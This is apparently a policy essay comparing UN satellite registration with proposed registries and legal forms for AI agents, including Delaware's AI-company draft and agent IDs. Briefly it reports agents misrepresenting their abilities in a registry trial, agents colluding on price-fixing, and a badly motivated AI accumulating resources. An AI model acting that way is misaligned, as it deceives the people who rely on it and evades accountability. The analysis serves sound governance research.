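Space law suggests a middle course, although this is an inference and not part of the A-corp proposal. The Liability Convention is strictest where the victim had no part in the activity. A wholesaler can check an A-corp's finances and refuse its order, so by filling the order it accepts some risk, as a satellite operator does by going into orbit. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no such choice. Limited liability is therefore easier to justify when the wholesaler bears the loss than when the pedestrian does.

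The theory that A-corps will govern themselves well is also untested. It assumes that AI managers will guard the company's money because they need it to pursue their goals, and so will share control only with AIs they have reason to trust. A fine has little effect on a manager if the owner replaces the money. Critics also worry that A-corps would give a badly motivated AI a lawful way to accumulate resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can at least see and confiscate property held by a registered company.

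### Delaware's draft

Delaware, the legal home of about 2.3 million businesses, has drafted something close to an A-corp. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. An AIC couldn't be the member of another AIC, which would prevent a chain of AI-run companies with nobody at the end of it.

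The public certificate that creates an AIC must name the member and a registered agent. The agent must have a Delaware office that is generally staffed during business hours, and must already serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs. The agent also keeps contact details for a human who represents the member, and the company must report any change within five days. A new owner becomes the member only when an amended public filing takes effect, so the register should never list the wrong member after a sale.

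The certificate shows that an AI agent runs the company but not which agent, and the draft bars it from including anything beyond a short list of information. A description of the AI's structure, abilities and training goes into the operating agreement, an internal document, and the member may replace the AI entirely. The wholesaler could therefore use the public record to find an owner, but not to learn whether the software that placed this order had cheated somebody else.

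Under the draft, an AI agent is presumed to know any fact it holds or could derive from its abilities and training, and to intend its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A court could then apply rules about knowledge and intent without first deciding whether software has either.

The member is not liable for the company's debts merely because it is the member. It can lose this protection if the company has too little capital, if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allows business outside the company's stated purpose. The Secretary of State would set a minimum capital requirement, and the member must add money when the company falls short, a duty that a creditor can enforce. With the same €9,000 bill and €500 in the bank, the wholesaler would have a second source of payment, the member, which a bare company might not provide.

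AICs would at first exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised 30-month trial. Participants must be Delaware entities, not individuals, and may test their agents only in dealings with other entities. Before any deal, the AIC must give the other side the participant's name, contact details and registration number, and explain the liability shield. By going ahead, the wholesaler would accept that only Delaware's Court of Chancery could hear a dispute, and suing there over 600 lamps from Rotterdam might cost more than the lamps are worth.

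Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates a defined target for responsibility and damages. They expect these systems' activity to move offshore if the United States offers no accountable home for it. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits participants. According to the news site Spotlight Delaware, she has also told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues. About a third of those revenues already come from fees and taxes on companies.

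John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. The AIC is therefore a voluntary exchange in which an owner accepts a public entry in return for protection. An owner who intends to cheat people has little reason to take part, because anonymity protects them better.

The proposal may also change considerably before anyone can use it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about it on 26 October. According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), the proposal was still a draft in November and nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Quinn also notes that a provision would keep many of the records companies submit to the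 sandbox's regulators out of public view.

### Legal persons with nobody in charge

A 2026 article by the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that proposals for AI personhood start from the wrong question and that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without an officeholder, and sometimes nobody can identify a human who should fill that role.

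Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups: those built and deployed by one firm, those built and deployed by separate, known firms, and the hardest cases, which have no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests each group against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. Every doctrine fails in the hardest cases because there is nobody to hold responsible. Declaring the agent a legal person would give the lawsuit a named defendant, but no representative, no assets and no means of stopping the agent.

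This argument is strong against bare personhood but weaker against Delaware's draft, which requires capital and a human representative and lets officials dissolve the company. A-corps would also have known owners. Both proposals still depend on somebody coming forward to create the company, which nobody does in Rajagopalan's hardest cases.

She proposes six requirements, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. Registration alone would be no more useful than a company form for finding an owner who is hiding. Verification could help if banks and sellers refused to deal with an agent that had no valid entry, because the wholesaler would then lose a sale but would not hand over the lamps.

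### Agents that users run themselves

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home is the principal, the deployer and the host. The developer may be in another country and not know that this copy exists. This is the easiest case if the user is known, because only the user could sensibly register the agent. But no company holds an account record that could lead an investigator to an unknown user's name.

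Satellites rarely present this problem. A student team can build one in a university workshop, but it still needs a rocket and a launch site, so at least one government is a launching state and has a reason to check what is on the rocket. For an agent on a home computer, the nearest equivalents to a launch site are the services it uses later, such as a bank account, an online marketplace or rented computing power, and an agent that only posts messages may need very few of them.

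Hadfield's separate proposal for registering the most advanced models would require buyers of AI services to verify that a model was registered. She leaves open whether the same should apply to a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own internal work, and thinks the answer depends on the risks of such models. For agents, a sensible dividing line might be whether they deal with outsiders. An agent that orders lamps from Rotterdam would then need an entry, but one that sorts a firm's own invoices would not.

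Even a firm that wants to comply may not know which agents it has to register. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now contain AI agents that staff use without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A firm would leave the agents it didn't know about out of the register, and it could still be liable for what they did.

### Agreeing on one registrant in advance

The best part of the space rule to apply to agents is that exactly one party has to register, while others can still be liable. A single registrant gives the wholesaler one place to start and avoids duplicate entries like those for the Symphonie satellites. Because the others can still be liable, the deployer and the principal can't escape a claim by registering the agent in the name of whichever of them has less money.

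The convention sets no deadline for the launching states to agree on which of them will register the object, but the obvious time is before launch, when each still needs the others' cooperation. After an accident, each has a reason to say that another should have registered it. A deployer could use its contract with the user to settle who registers an agent before the agent first deals with an outsider. Most users would probably accept whatever the contract said, so the law would need to stop deployers from routinely passing the duty to users who could not carry it out.

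An agent registry should also have a default registrant for cases in which nobody agrees to register. The INMARSAT satellites went unregistered because every plausible state could decline. A rule for agents could make the deployer the registrant unless another eligible party has already filed. If an agent runs on a user's own machine, the user is the deployer.

Transfers of agents need a different rule from transfers of satellites. Keeping launching states liable permanently makes some sense, since much of a satellite's danger comes from its mass and orbit, which the launch largely determines. An agent's danger depends more on the instructions and permissions it receives later. The seller should answer for what the agent did before the sale, and the buyer for what it does on new instructions, while the developer stays liable for defects in the model. The old entry should stay in force until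 the new owner's takes effect, as in the Delaware draft.

Naming a single registrant for each agent doesn't settle who answers for harm that several agents cause together. Blycha and colleagues suggest that agents from different organisations might cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means, such as price-fixing. If four suppliers' agents drive up the price of bicycle lamps, a wholesaler could look up the agents and find four different owners, each of whom could truthfully say that its agent never set the market price alone.

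## What an entry says and how it is kept current

A satellite's entry in the UN register, which UNOOSA keeps, is short. Article IV of the Registration Convention lists the facts that the state of registry must send.

| Field | What the state supplies |
| --- | --- |
| Launching state | The name of each launching state |
| Designator or registration number | A code for the object, such as the international designator, which combines the year, the number of the launch and a letter |
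| Launch | The date, and the territory or location |
| Nodal period | The time between one northward crossing of the equator and the next |
| Inclination | The angle between the orbit and the equator |
| Apogee | The orbit's greatest height |
| Perigee | Its lowest height |
| General function | What the object is for |

The list does not include the owner, the operator or an emergency contact. UNOOSA's model registration form has space for some of these details, but they are voluntary. China uses the form. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues report that most of China's entries give the owner or operator as "China", while a few name an organisation such as Tsinghua University. Naming the country is enough for a government with a damage claim, but a satellite operator who wants to discuss a close approach would need a telephone number.

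### Why the orbital figures cannot predict a collision

Orbital Focus, a satellite-tracking website, lists figures of this kind for COSMO-SkyMed 5, an Italian radar satellite launched in early January 2026. On 3 January its period was 97.20 minutes, its inclination 97.86 degrees, its apogee 627 kilometres and its perigee 622 kilometres. These figures come from tracking rather than a government's declaration, but the orbital part of a UN entry looks much the same.

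The four numbers give the size, shape and tilt of the orbit. The period adds little because it follows almost entirely from the two heights. The numbers don't show which way the tilted orbit faces, where its lowest point lies, or where the satellite is along its path at a given time, so two satellites with identical figures could be on opposite sides of the Earth.

Old figures make prediction even harder. COSMO-SkyMed 5 occasionally adjusts its orbit with a thruster, and by 17 January its period was 97.13 minutes, a change of 4.2 seconds in two weeks. The satellite travels about 7.5 kilometres a second and completes almost 15 orbits a day, so anyone who knew its exact position on 17 January but used the older period would misplace it by about 470 kilometres after one day.

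The same figures can still help identify the satellite. In January its inclination varied by 0.03 degrees and its apogee by 4 kilometres, so an observer could easily tell its orbit from that of a satellite with an inclination of 53 degrees. But many Earth-observation satellites use similar near-polar orbits, and to tell those apart the observer would also need the designator and launch date.

### From the operator to the UN

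UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) emphasises that national registration comes first. It starts when the operator gives its government the details. In the United States, the Defense Department, NASA and the Transportation Department each oversee different kinds of launch. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, all three send their information to the State Department, which reconciles it and forwards a single list to UNOOSA with a *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note.

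UNOOSA adds administrative information to the submission and issues it as a UN document in all the official languages. In 2024 its staff were still typing the contents of diplomatic notes into a database, and work on an online platform had only just started.

The convention requires states to send the information "as soon as practicable", but sets no deadline in days and no penalty for lateness. Governments that took part in UNOOSA's 2023 study interpreted the phrase as anything from days to years. The vague wording makes practical sense when one rocket releases about a hundred small satellites, because an operator may need weeks or months to identify its own and cannot report the orbit until then. But the operator knows the satellite's owner and purpose before launch, so a stricter treaty could have set an early deadline for those facts and a later one for the orbital figures.

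Some registries have set their own limits, which Masson-Zwaan and colleagues describe.

| Registry | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Launch and verification | 5 days | The operator sends its information to Roscosmos, the space agency |
| Russia | Roscosmos receives the application | 7 days | Roscosmos enters the object in the national registry |
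| China | Entry in the national registry | 60 days | The authorities notify the UN through the foreign ministry |
| China | A substantial change, such as a break-up | 60 days | The registrant amends the national entry |
| ESA | Launch | 1 month | ESA notifies the UN |
| ESA | A change of status | 1 month | ESA notifies the UN |

Russia's limits are the shortest, but they cover only the steps up to its own registry. China's 60 days for notifying the UN begin after domestic registration, so the time from launch is longer. ESA's limit covers the whole period from launch to notification, but ESA can meet it more easily because it had registered only 77 objects by June 2024, compared with 9,621 for the United States.

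The United Nations convention requires very little after the first notification. A state "may, from time to time" send additional information, and it must report that an object has left Earth orbit, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable". A satellite can therefore fail or move to a different orbit without its entry changing.

China's own rules go further and require amendments when a satellite changes orbit, breaks up, stops working or re-enters the atmosphere. But China does not tell the UN about failures and re-entries, so its national registry may be accurate while the international one is out of date.

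ESA's policy requires reporting significant, permanent changes of orbit and permanent changes in an object's condition or function. Small thruster firings like those of COSMO-SkyMed 5 would not count. ESA's managers must also notify the agency's registry six months before a planned launch or an expected re-entry, so that its staff have time to prepare.

### The queue and the missing index

Even a state that submits its information promptly may have to wait for UNOOSA to publish it. On 23 February 2026 UNOOSA listed 24 submissions it was still processing, from 16 states and Eumetsat, the European weather-satellite organisation. A submission can cover many satellites, so the number of objects waiting was probably larger. UNOOSA did not say when each submission had arrived, so the list does not show how long any of them had waited.

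The UN doesn't publish submissions in the order of their document numbers. In UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026), South Korea's submission, number 1306, was no longer in processing, while Italy's, number 1228, still was. In 2023, a COPUOS working group suggested that states could get around such delays by putting information about their constellations on public websites, linked to their national registries, until the UN version came out.

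Most people search the register through UNOOSA's Online Index, which dates from 2001. The official record is the series of UN documents, and the index is only a finding aid, though it also covers satellites that nobody has registered. UNOOSA puts details from other sources in square brackets and highlights them in green, so readers can tell them apart from what states have declared.

In June 2026 the register's web page carried a notice that the index was unavailable because of mandatory changes to the website's IT infrastructure. The notice gave no date for when the index would return. The official documents still existed, but finding the one for a particular satellite was much harder without the index.

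### What an agent's entry could contain

Parts of the UN form would suit an AI agent well. An entry could name the principal and deployer instead of the launching states, and give the agent's ID, start date and general purpose. The four orbital figures have no equivalent, because no short set of numbers describes how an agent will behave. Proposals for agent IDs use documents and links instead.

Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an ID its *attributes*. They tentatively suggest that deployers start with a system card (a document describing what an AI system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to ancestor and descendant agents. If agents come to run for long periods, each could have its own incident record as well.

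An incident record might cover a single instance, everything a particular user's agents have done, or every incident involving hospitals and one dated version of GPT-4. A hospital choosing a system would want the last of these. The wholesaler in Rotterdam would want the second, for the buyer it is dealing with.

Such a record would need contributions from people other than the registrant, which the UN register does not accept. A supplier could report an unpaid bill, but a competitor could invent one. The registry could partly solve this by adapting UNOOSA's use of square brackets, marking each statement as the deployer's declaration, an outsider's complaint or something an auditor has checked. Someone would still have to decide when to remove a false complaint.

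The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database with a narrower purpose, in which providers must register most kinds of high-risk AI system before putting them on the market. An entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a brief description of its data and operating logic, and the member states where it is available. It also shows whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

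The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, so an agent that buys bicycle lamps would normally not qualify. Even for a high-risk system, the provider's entry would not show whose agent had placed an order. Practical experience will also take time, because the EU has postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

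Registries of software packages are another model. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry where people or other agents can find an agent to reuse. The publisher submits a *manifest*, a structured file listing the agent's abilities, the inputs it accepts, the permissions it needs and the other software it depends on. The paper's example is an agent that reviews proposed code changes, with a rule in its manifest against writing directly to the main version of the program.

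When someone publishes an agent, AgentHub checks the manifest against a fixed format and stores it under a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Any change produces a different hash, so a user can check that the manifest is the one the publisher registered. The publisher must issue a new version to change the manifest. Test results are attached to one version and do not automatically carry over to the next.

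A version can later become deprecated, retired or revoked. Deprecation warns users to move to something else. After retirement or revocation, the registry stops supplying the version to software. The registry logs each change with the time and reason, and nobody can erase earlier lines. Pautsch and colleagues have good reason to treat removal carefully. In the "left-pad" incident, removing one trivial package from npm, a large software registry, disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it.

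A well-formed manifest may still be untrue. In a trial by Pautsch and colleagues with eight agents and 24 requests, searching the agents' written descriptions put the right agent first 83 per cent of the time. Adding interviews with the agents lowered this to about 74 per cent and raised the time per request from roughly half a second to 101 seconds. Some agents also misrepresented their abilities. The trial was small and tested only how well people could find agents. Pautsch and colleagues had not yet measured how quickly a revocation would reach other copies of the registry.

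AgentHub also describes agents as products. The wholesaler could learn from its manifest what the buyer's software was supposed to do, but the manifest would identify the software's publisher, not the customer who owed the money.

### Why an agent's entry goes out of date sooner

COSMO-SkyMed 5 had nearly the same orbit at the end of January as at the beginning, but an AI agent can change substantially in an afternoon. Its deployer may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and its user may rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. Blycha and colleagues add that agents can change through learning and experience, and act in ways their deployers did not foresee.

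Documentation already lags behind such changes. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 but had not updated the system card since the first release. An agent ID could therefore be authentic and link to the official card, yet the card might not accurately describe the model in use. They suggest regular audits, which would find some errors, but others could go unnoticed between audits.

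Entries can also become outdated because nobody maintains them. Pautsch and colleagues warn that an abandoned agent may continue to appear in searches as though it were working properly. Users would need to see when an entry was last confirmed. A registry could also let entries lapse unless the deployer renewed them, much as expiring credentials do.

Requiring an update after every change would produce a huge number of trivial notices. ESA's distinction between routine adjustments and lasting changes is a better starting point. For agents, though, the test should be whether outsiders would rely on the changed fact, because even a change that lasts only an hour can matter to them.

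Suppose a firm uses an agent to buy bicycle parts. If the firm tells it to look for lamps instead of tyres, the agent's instructions change but the buyer and the agent's powers stay the same, so recording the change in the firm's private log is enough. If the firm instead told the agent to start selling parts to the public, the purpose in its entry would be wrong and somebody should correct it.

On Tuesday the deployer switches to another model. Chan and colleagues would give the system a new identifier, as they would after fine-tuning. The agent therefore needs a new entry linked to the old one, because the old card and test results may no longer apply. The deployer knows about the switch in advance, so it can prepare the entry early, as ESA's managers do for a launch.

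On Wednesday the firm connects the agent to a bank account and lets it spend up to €10,000 without approval. The model is the same, but a mistake could now cost suppliers much more. The firm should update the entry before the agent makes its first payment. The same applies to any tool that lets an agent do something new to outsiders, such as telephoning them, but not to a better spelling checker.

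If an attacker takes control of an agent that places orders, the deployer should mark its entry as suspended as soon as it finds out, even if it expects to fix the problem the same day. A 60-day limit for updating the entry would be too long, since the agent could place thousands of orders in that time.

A deployer can automate most of these updates. Its software already tracks which model an agent is running and which tools it can use, so it could send changes to the registry within seconds and without a diplomatic note. Changes to an agent's instructions are harder to report. Software can easily detect new wording, but it may not detect that one added sentence has given the agent a different purpose. The entry for an agent on a user's own computer is even harder to keep current, because the registry would depend on the user to keep the reporting software running.

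The registry should also keep earlier versions of each entry. If a payment fails in June for an order the wholesaler accepted in March, the wholesaler needs to know who was responsible for the agent in March. A log like AgentHub's would preserve that information. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain available after its agent has stopped, but note that banks must keep their records for set periods. For agents that make contracts, a sensible minimum would be the time limit for suing.

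### Public and confidential entries

The Registration Convention gives everyone "full and open access" to the UN register. Hadfield proposes two registries for AI, one for agents and one for frontier models, which are the most advanced. The agent registry would also be open to everyone, because the people an agent deals with need to find out who is responsible for it. The model registry would be confidential to the government. Developers would report how much computing power and data they used in training, where the data came from, the number of parameters in the model, the tests they had run and what they knew of the model's abilities and risks.

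Hadfield wants this information to help officials understand a technology that private companies mostly develop in secret. Developers would not have to pass a particular test, but they would face penalties for fraud or incomplete disclosure. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably makes developers more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the disclosures, so the registry would depend heavily on expert staff.

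Even the confidential registry would have to reveal whether a model's registration was valid. Commercial buyers would have a duty to check this, perhaps every time their software used the model. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

Under this arrangement, an outage would be much more serious than the loss of UNOOSA's index. If the checking service failed, buyers' software would have to either stop using registered models or continue without knowing whether one was suspended. Stopping could halt ordinary business, while continuing would give an attacker a reason to disable the service. The rules could reasonably differ by risk, with a short grace period for drafting an email and none for moving large sums of money.

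An agent's entry could also combine public and restricted information. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity. An agent's instructions may contain both private details and evidence that somebody has tampered with the agent. A deployer could tell a supplier whether it had found such evidence without showing the full instructions. The supplier would have to trust the deployer's check, and anyone who receives the restricted information can pass it on.

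A public ID can expose a user even if it doesn't include a name. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details in incident reports may reveal who was using an agent. Companies could also track a person's habits by recording the same ID across many websites, much as they do with cookies. These risks are greatest for individuals whose agents run for months.

Businesses could reasonably appear by name, since company registers already identify them. For a private person, the public entry could name the deployer and give an address for legal papers. The deployer would hold the user's identity and disclose it only under a court order. But the cost of obtaining that order might deter the wholesaler from pursuing an unpaid bill of €9,000. The law could solve this by requiring the deployer either to identify the user promptly or to answer the claim itself.

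## How much is registered, and why the rest is not

States have registered most of their satellites, but the reported share has fallen from about 98 per cent in the Registration Convention's first decade to about 85 per cent now. Much of the recent fall looks like late paperwork. Researchers who examined the older missing registrations one by one attributed only about 4 per cent of them to deliberate omission. People who run AI agents would often have stronger reasons than states to avoid registering, and a better chance of getting away with it.

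### Registration rates since 1976

Perek took his figure for the convention's first ten years from a UN report and also covered the following ten years. McDowell, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, counted every payload launched through 2016. A payload is an object that does something useful in space, as opposed to a rocket stage or debris. The more recent figures come from UNOOSA sources, including its annual report for 2024, *From Strategy to Action* (2025) and its Online Index.

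| Launches covered | Registered | Launched | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,438 | 1,474 | 97.6% | Perek |
| November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,225 | 1,297 | 94.5% | Perek |
| All up to the end of 2016 | 7,106 | 7,575 | 93.8% | McDowell |
| All up to late 2023 | 15,550 | Almost 17,000 | About 91% | UNOOSA |
| All up to June 2024 | About 16,500 | About 18,500 | About 89% | Masson-Zwaan and colleagues |
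| All up to the end of 2024 | 18,123 | 20,339 | 89.1% | UNOOSA |
| All, on UNOOSA's web page in July 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 88% | UNOOSA |
| All, in a presentation of September 2025 | About 19,928 | About 21,750 | About 91.5% | UNOOSA |
| All, on UNOOSA's web page in February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 85% | UNOOSA |

These figures don't form a single series. Perek's two rows each cover about ten years of launches, so they can be compared. McDowell counted from the first satellites and allowed eleven months after the last launch for registrations to arrive. UNOOSA also counts from the first satellites but allows no extra time, so satellites launched too recently to be registered lower its rate. Comparing 97.6 per cent with 85 per cent therefore exaggerates the decline.

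The registered share did fall in the convention's first twenty years, however. Perek grouped the launches into five-year periods and found that the unregistered share rose from 0.9 per cent in 1976–1980 (5 of 587 payloads) to 8.6 per cent in 1991–1995 (51 of 593), a trend he called "alarming". He checked registrations up to the end of 1997, which gave every government at least two years to file, so ordinary delay can't explain much of the increase. Most of the unregistered satellites belonged to states or organisations outside the convention, such as INTELSAT.

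Governments sometimes register satellites late, so even the registration rate for the 1980s can still change. According to *Complications*, a companion page to McDowell's tables, Canada and France eventually registered all the satellites they had missed, and Spain and South Korea cleared their backlogs in 1996.

The recent fall has more to do with delay. At the end of 2024, 2,216 satellites and other functional craft had no entry. *Indian Space Situational Awareness Report (ISSAR) for 2025 Released*, from India's space agency, ISRO, counts 4,198 operational satellites that reached orbit in 2025, which brings the total to about 24,500. If UNOOSA's 85 per cent describes the position around the end of that year, about 3,700 craft had no entry by then, and states registered about 2,700 during 2025. That is more than the 2,434 they registered in 2024, but fewer than the number that reached orbit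 in 2025.

Nearly all the delay before one group of Starlink satellites counted as registered was on the American side. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025) is a 34-page list of objects that the United States launched in May and June 2025, beginning with 28 Starlink satellites that went up together on 2 May. The American mission in Vienna sent the list on 29 September, 150 days after that launch, and UN staff entered the data in the register four days later. The official document is dated 23 December, and UNOOSA still listed it as being in processing two months after that.

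Delays of this length are not new. Perek found in the 1990s that most announcements took several months, with the fastest taking about one month and the slowest more than a year. Countries were then launching only about 120 payloads a year, so a five-month wait would have left about 50 unregistered at any one time. At the 2025 launch rate, the same wait leaves about 1,750 unregistered.

That would explain nearly half of the 3,700 missing entries. The older omissions in McDowell's count explain at most another 469. The remaining 1,500 or so were launched after 2016, and their governments have either taken longer than five months or will never register them, but the totals don't show which. A better measure would be how many of the satellites launched in a given year had entries two years later. McDowell applied a similar rule in 2015, when he declined to call satellites from 2014 delinquent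 because diplomacy is so slow.

The global registration rate now depends heavily on when the United States files its registrations. BryceTech reports that SpaceX launched 85 per cent of all spacecraft in 2025, many of them its own Starlink satellites. If the State Department filed every month with no backlog, the global rate would rise sharply without any change by other countries.

The 91.5 per cent in UNOOSA's September 2025 presentation doesn't fit the trend, most likely because it was calculated from an old launch count. The total in the presentation was about 21,750 craft, only 1,400 more than at the end of 2024. At the average pace for 2025, the total would have passed that number in early May and reached about 23,300 by the time of the presentation. Dividing the same number of registrations by 23,300 gives 86 per cent, which is close to the figures on UNOOSA's web page.

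### How anyone knows what is missing

A register does not show which satellites are missing from it, so UNOOSA's staff compare states' declarations with lists that other people have compiled. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues explain that the main sources are the American catalogue on Space-Track, ESA's database of space objects, national registries that governments have put online, and reports from governments about other countries' satellites. Staff also read news stories, blogs and operators' websites. They then add the unregistered satellites to the Online Index, where a government can look up which of its satellites it has not registered.

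Outsiders have done the same work. McDowell began compiling his own edition of the register in the 1990s because the official documents were scattered and hard to find. Perek compared governments' announcements with launch data from COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, then checked his results against McDowell's list and UNOOSA's. The three lists matched in most cases. In a few, Perek was unsure whether the object should have been registered, or whether a passing mention in a government's letter counted as registration.

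The independent lists sometimes have gaps too. In 1995 Japan launched a German satellite called EXPRESS, which circled the Earth several times without getting an entry in the American catalogue or an international designation. Its discovery in Ghana, where it had landed, proved that it had reached orbit. McDowell also lists a rumoured secret American satellite, PROWLER, which he believes the United States deliberately left out of the catalogue. His source is Ted Molczan, an amateur satellite observer.

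The register also contains false and incomplete entries. China registered a satellite from November 1974 that never reached space because its launch failed, and the United States registered a payload that didn't exist. Some American entries had no orbital data, or had figures that were obviously wrong. A simple count of entries would include all of these as successful registrations.

The rate also depends slightly on what counts as a payload, but the awkward cases are less than 1 per cent of the total. Among about 6,500 satellites, *Complications* describes 52 such cases, including capsules of cremated remains, dummy spacecraft and experiments bolted to spent rocket stages. Deciding which state should have registered a satellite is harder, and McDowell sometimes had to choose between governments that each denied responsibility.

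### Why 469 payloads had no entry

McDowell and two specialists in space law and policy, Ram Jakhu and Bhupendra Jasani, studied why states had failed to register 469 payloads launched before 2017. *Unregistered Satellites* gives a suspected reason for each one.

| Suspected reason | Payloads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The launching state considered it outside the register's scope | 87 | 18.6% |
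| Probably deliberate omission | 20 | 4.3% |
| Accidental omission | 140 | 29.9% |
| Dispute or confusion over who should register | 76 | 16.2% |
| The state was not taking part | 66 | 14.1% |
| The state took part intermittently, for no known reason | 17 | 3.6% |
| The state was late | 63 | 13.4% |

Accidents and disputes together account for 216 payloads, or 46 per cent. Of 7,575 launches, 20 were probably deliberate omissions, or about one in 380.

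Many of the accidental omissions happened in batches. The United States forgot to register all 21 payloads it launched in September and December 2013, and ESA forgot all 6 it launched in 2011 and 2012. Another 11 are Soviet satellites from the summer of 1970, which McDowell suspects were left out because a single document went missing. These three lapses account for more than a quarter of the accidental omissions. Iridium 33, an American communications satellite that flew on a foreign rocket and was destroyed in a collision in 2009, was also left out by accident.

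More than half of the disputed payloads belonged to INTELSAT and INMARSAT, which no government wanted to register. Another 14 were satellites for Galileo, the European Union's navigation system. ESA managed them, but no one had registered them. AsiaSat 3 was overlooked when Hong Kong's satellites passed from Britain to China. Joint ownership across countries could also make it unclear which country was responsible, as with a satellite owned by Japanese and South Korean companies.

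Most of the states that were not taking part had never registered anything. They included Iran, Singapore, Switzerland and Vietnam, as well as Taiwan, which has no UN mission through which to file. Of the late payloads, 21 were Chinese. China's most recent filing had covered launches only up to August 2016, so many of the 21 were probably late only because China had not yet made its next filing. Israel's 15 are harder to excuse, since its last filing had been in 1995.

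Nearly half of the 87 payloads that states considered outside the register's scope were small instrument packages and subsatellites. Another 32 were early American satellites that came down before the UN created the register. The Soviet Union retroactively registered its early satellites, but the United States did not.

The 20 probable deliberate omissions include 6 Soviet planetary probes that got stuck in Earth orbit, which Moscow never acknowledged, and 2 Soviet space weapons tests from 1966. China left out 2 military satellites and, when it registered its older launches, 6 payloads built in Shanghai. The others are a South African military satellite that Russia supplied, PROWLER, and the two manoeuvrable American spacecraft that the United States catalogued as debris. Most of these states were hiding a failure or a military project. They could hardly hide the objects themselves, since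 all but PROWLER were in the public catalogue in some form.

The reasons governments gave UNOOSA for its 2023 study fit this classification fairly well. Some said they were not parties to the convention, that students had built the satellite, or that it had already fallen back to Earth. Others had expected another state to register it or were still waiting for details from the operator. Several said they were preparing entries for some or all of their missing satellites, and the project led to registrations of old satellites. States that registered a satellite once the UN asked about it were probably not hiding it, although officials who were hiding one would have been unlikely to admit it in an interview.

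The classification has the same weakness, because three researchers had to infer governments' motives from the outside. They put a question mark beside 4 American military satellites that they classed as accidental omissions. If those 4 were deliberate, along with the 17 from states that took part intermittently and Israel's 15, the deliberate total would rise from 20 to 56. That would be 12 per cent of the unregistered payloads, but still less than 1 per cent of everything launched.

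UNOOSA found that some governments regard military and intelligence satellites as "deniable" and see no need to register them. Others register them under descriptions such as "practical applications and uses of space technology", which would fit almost anything in orbit. These entries name a responsible state but don't reveal what the satellite is for. The 4 per cent figure counts only missing entries, so it doesn't include satellites registered this way.

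The data are also old. More than two-thirds of all satellites have been launched since the end of 2016, most of them for large constellations. The reasons for today's gaps may be different, and lateness almost certainly explains a larger share of them. Evasion may have become proportionally rarer simply because Starlink has added so many ordinary commercial satellites to the total.

### What developers disclose about AI agents

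Governments already run some registers of AI. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish descriptions of algorithms that public bodies use, and China requires providers of certain recommendation algorithms and public generative AI services to file details with its internet regulator. Anyone can count the published entries, but calculating a compliance rate would require a separate list of the algorithms in use, and these registers have no equivalent of Space-Track. If a ministry forgets to declare a program that flags suspicious benefit claims, outsiders may never notice.

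Researchers themselves compile the most detailed public record of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. This second edition goes into more depth than the first, which covered 67 systems (Center for AI Policy, *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight*, 2025).

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept those that could plan and carry out general tasks with little supervision. An agent also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills, and either the agent or its developer had to be important. A developer valued at $1 billion or more would qualify, for example. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser or computer, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

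They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites and published papers, 1,350 fields in all. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only 23 per cent replied, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The Index is closer to a list of satellites compiled from manufacturers' brochures than to a satellite register or catalogue. Developers had no duty to declare anything to it, and nobody observed what the agents did.

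Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17 per cent. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty, or 56 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the rest of the Index. Developers were fairly willing to explain what a product was and could do, but much less willing to publish how they had tested it for harm.

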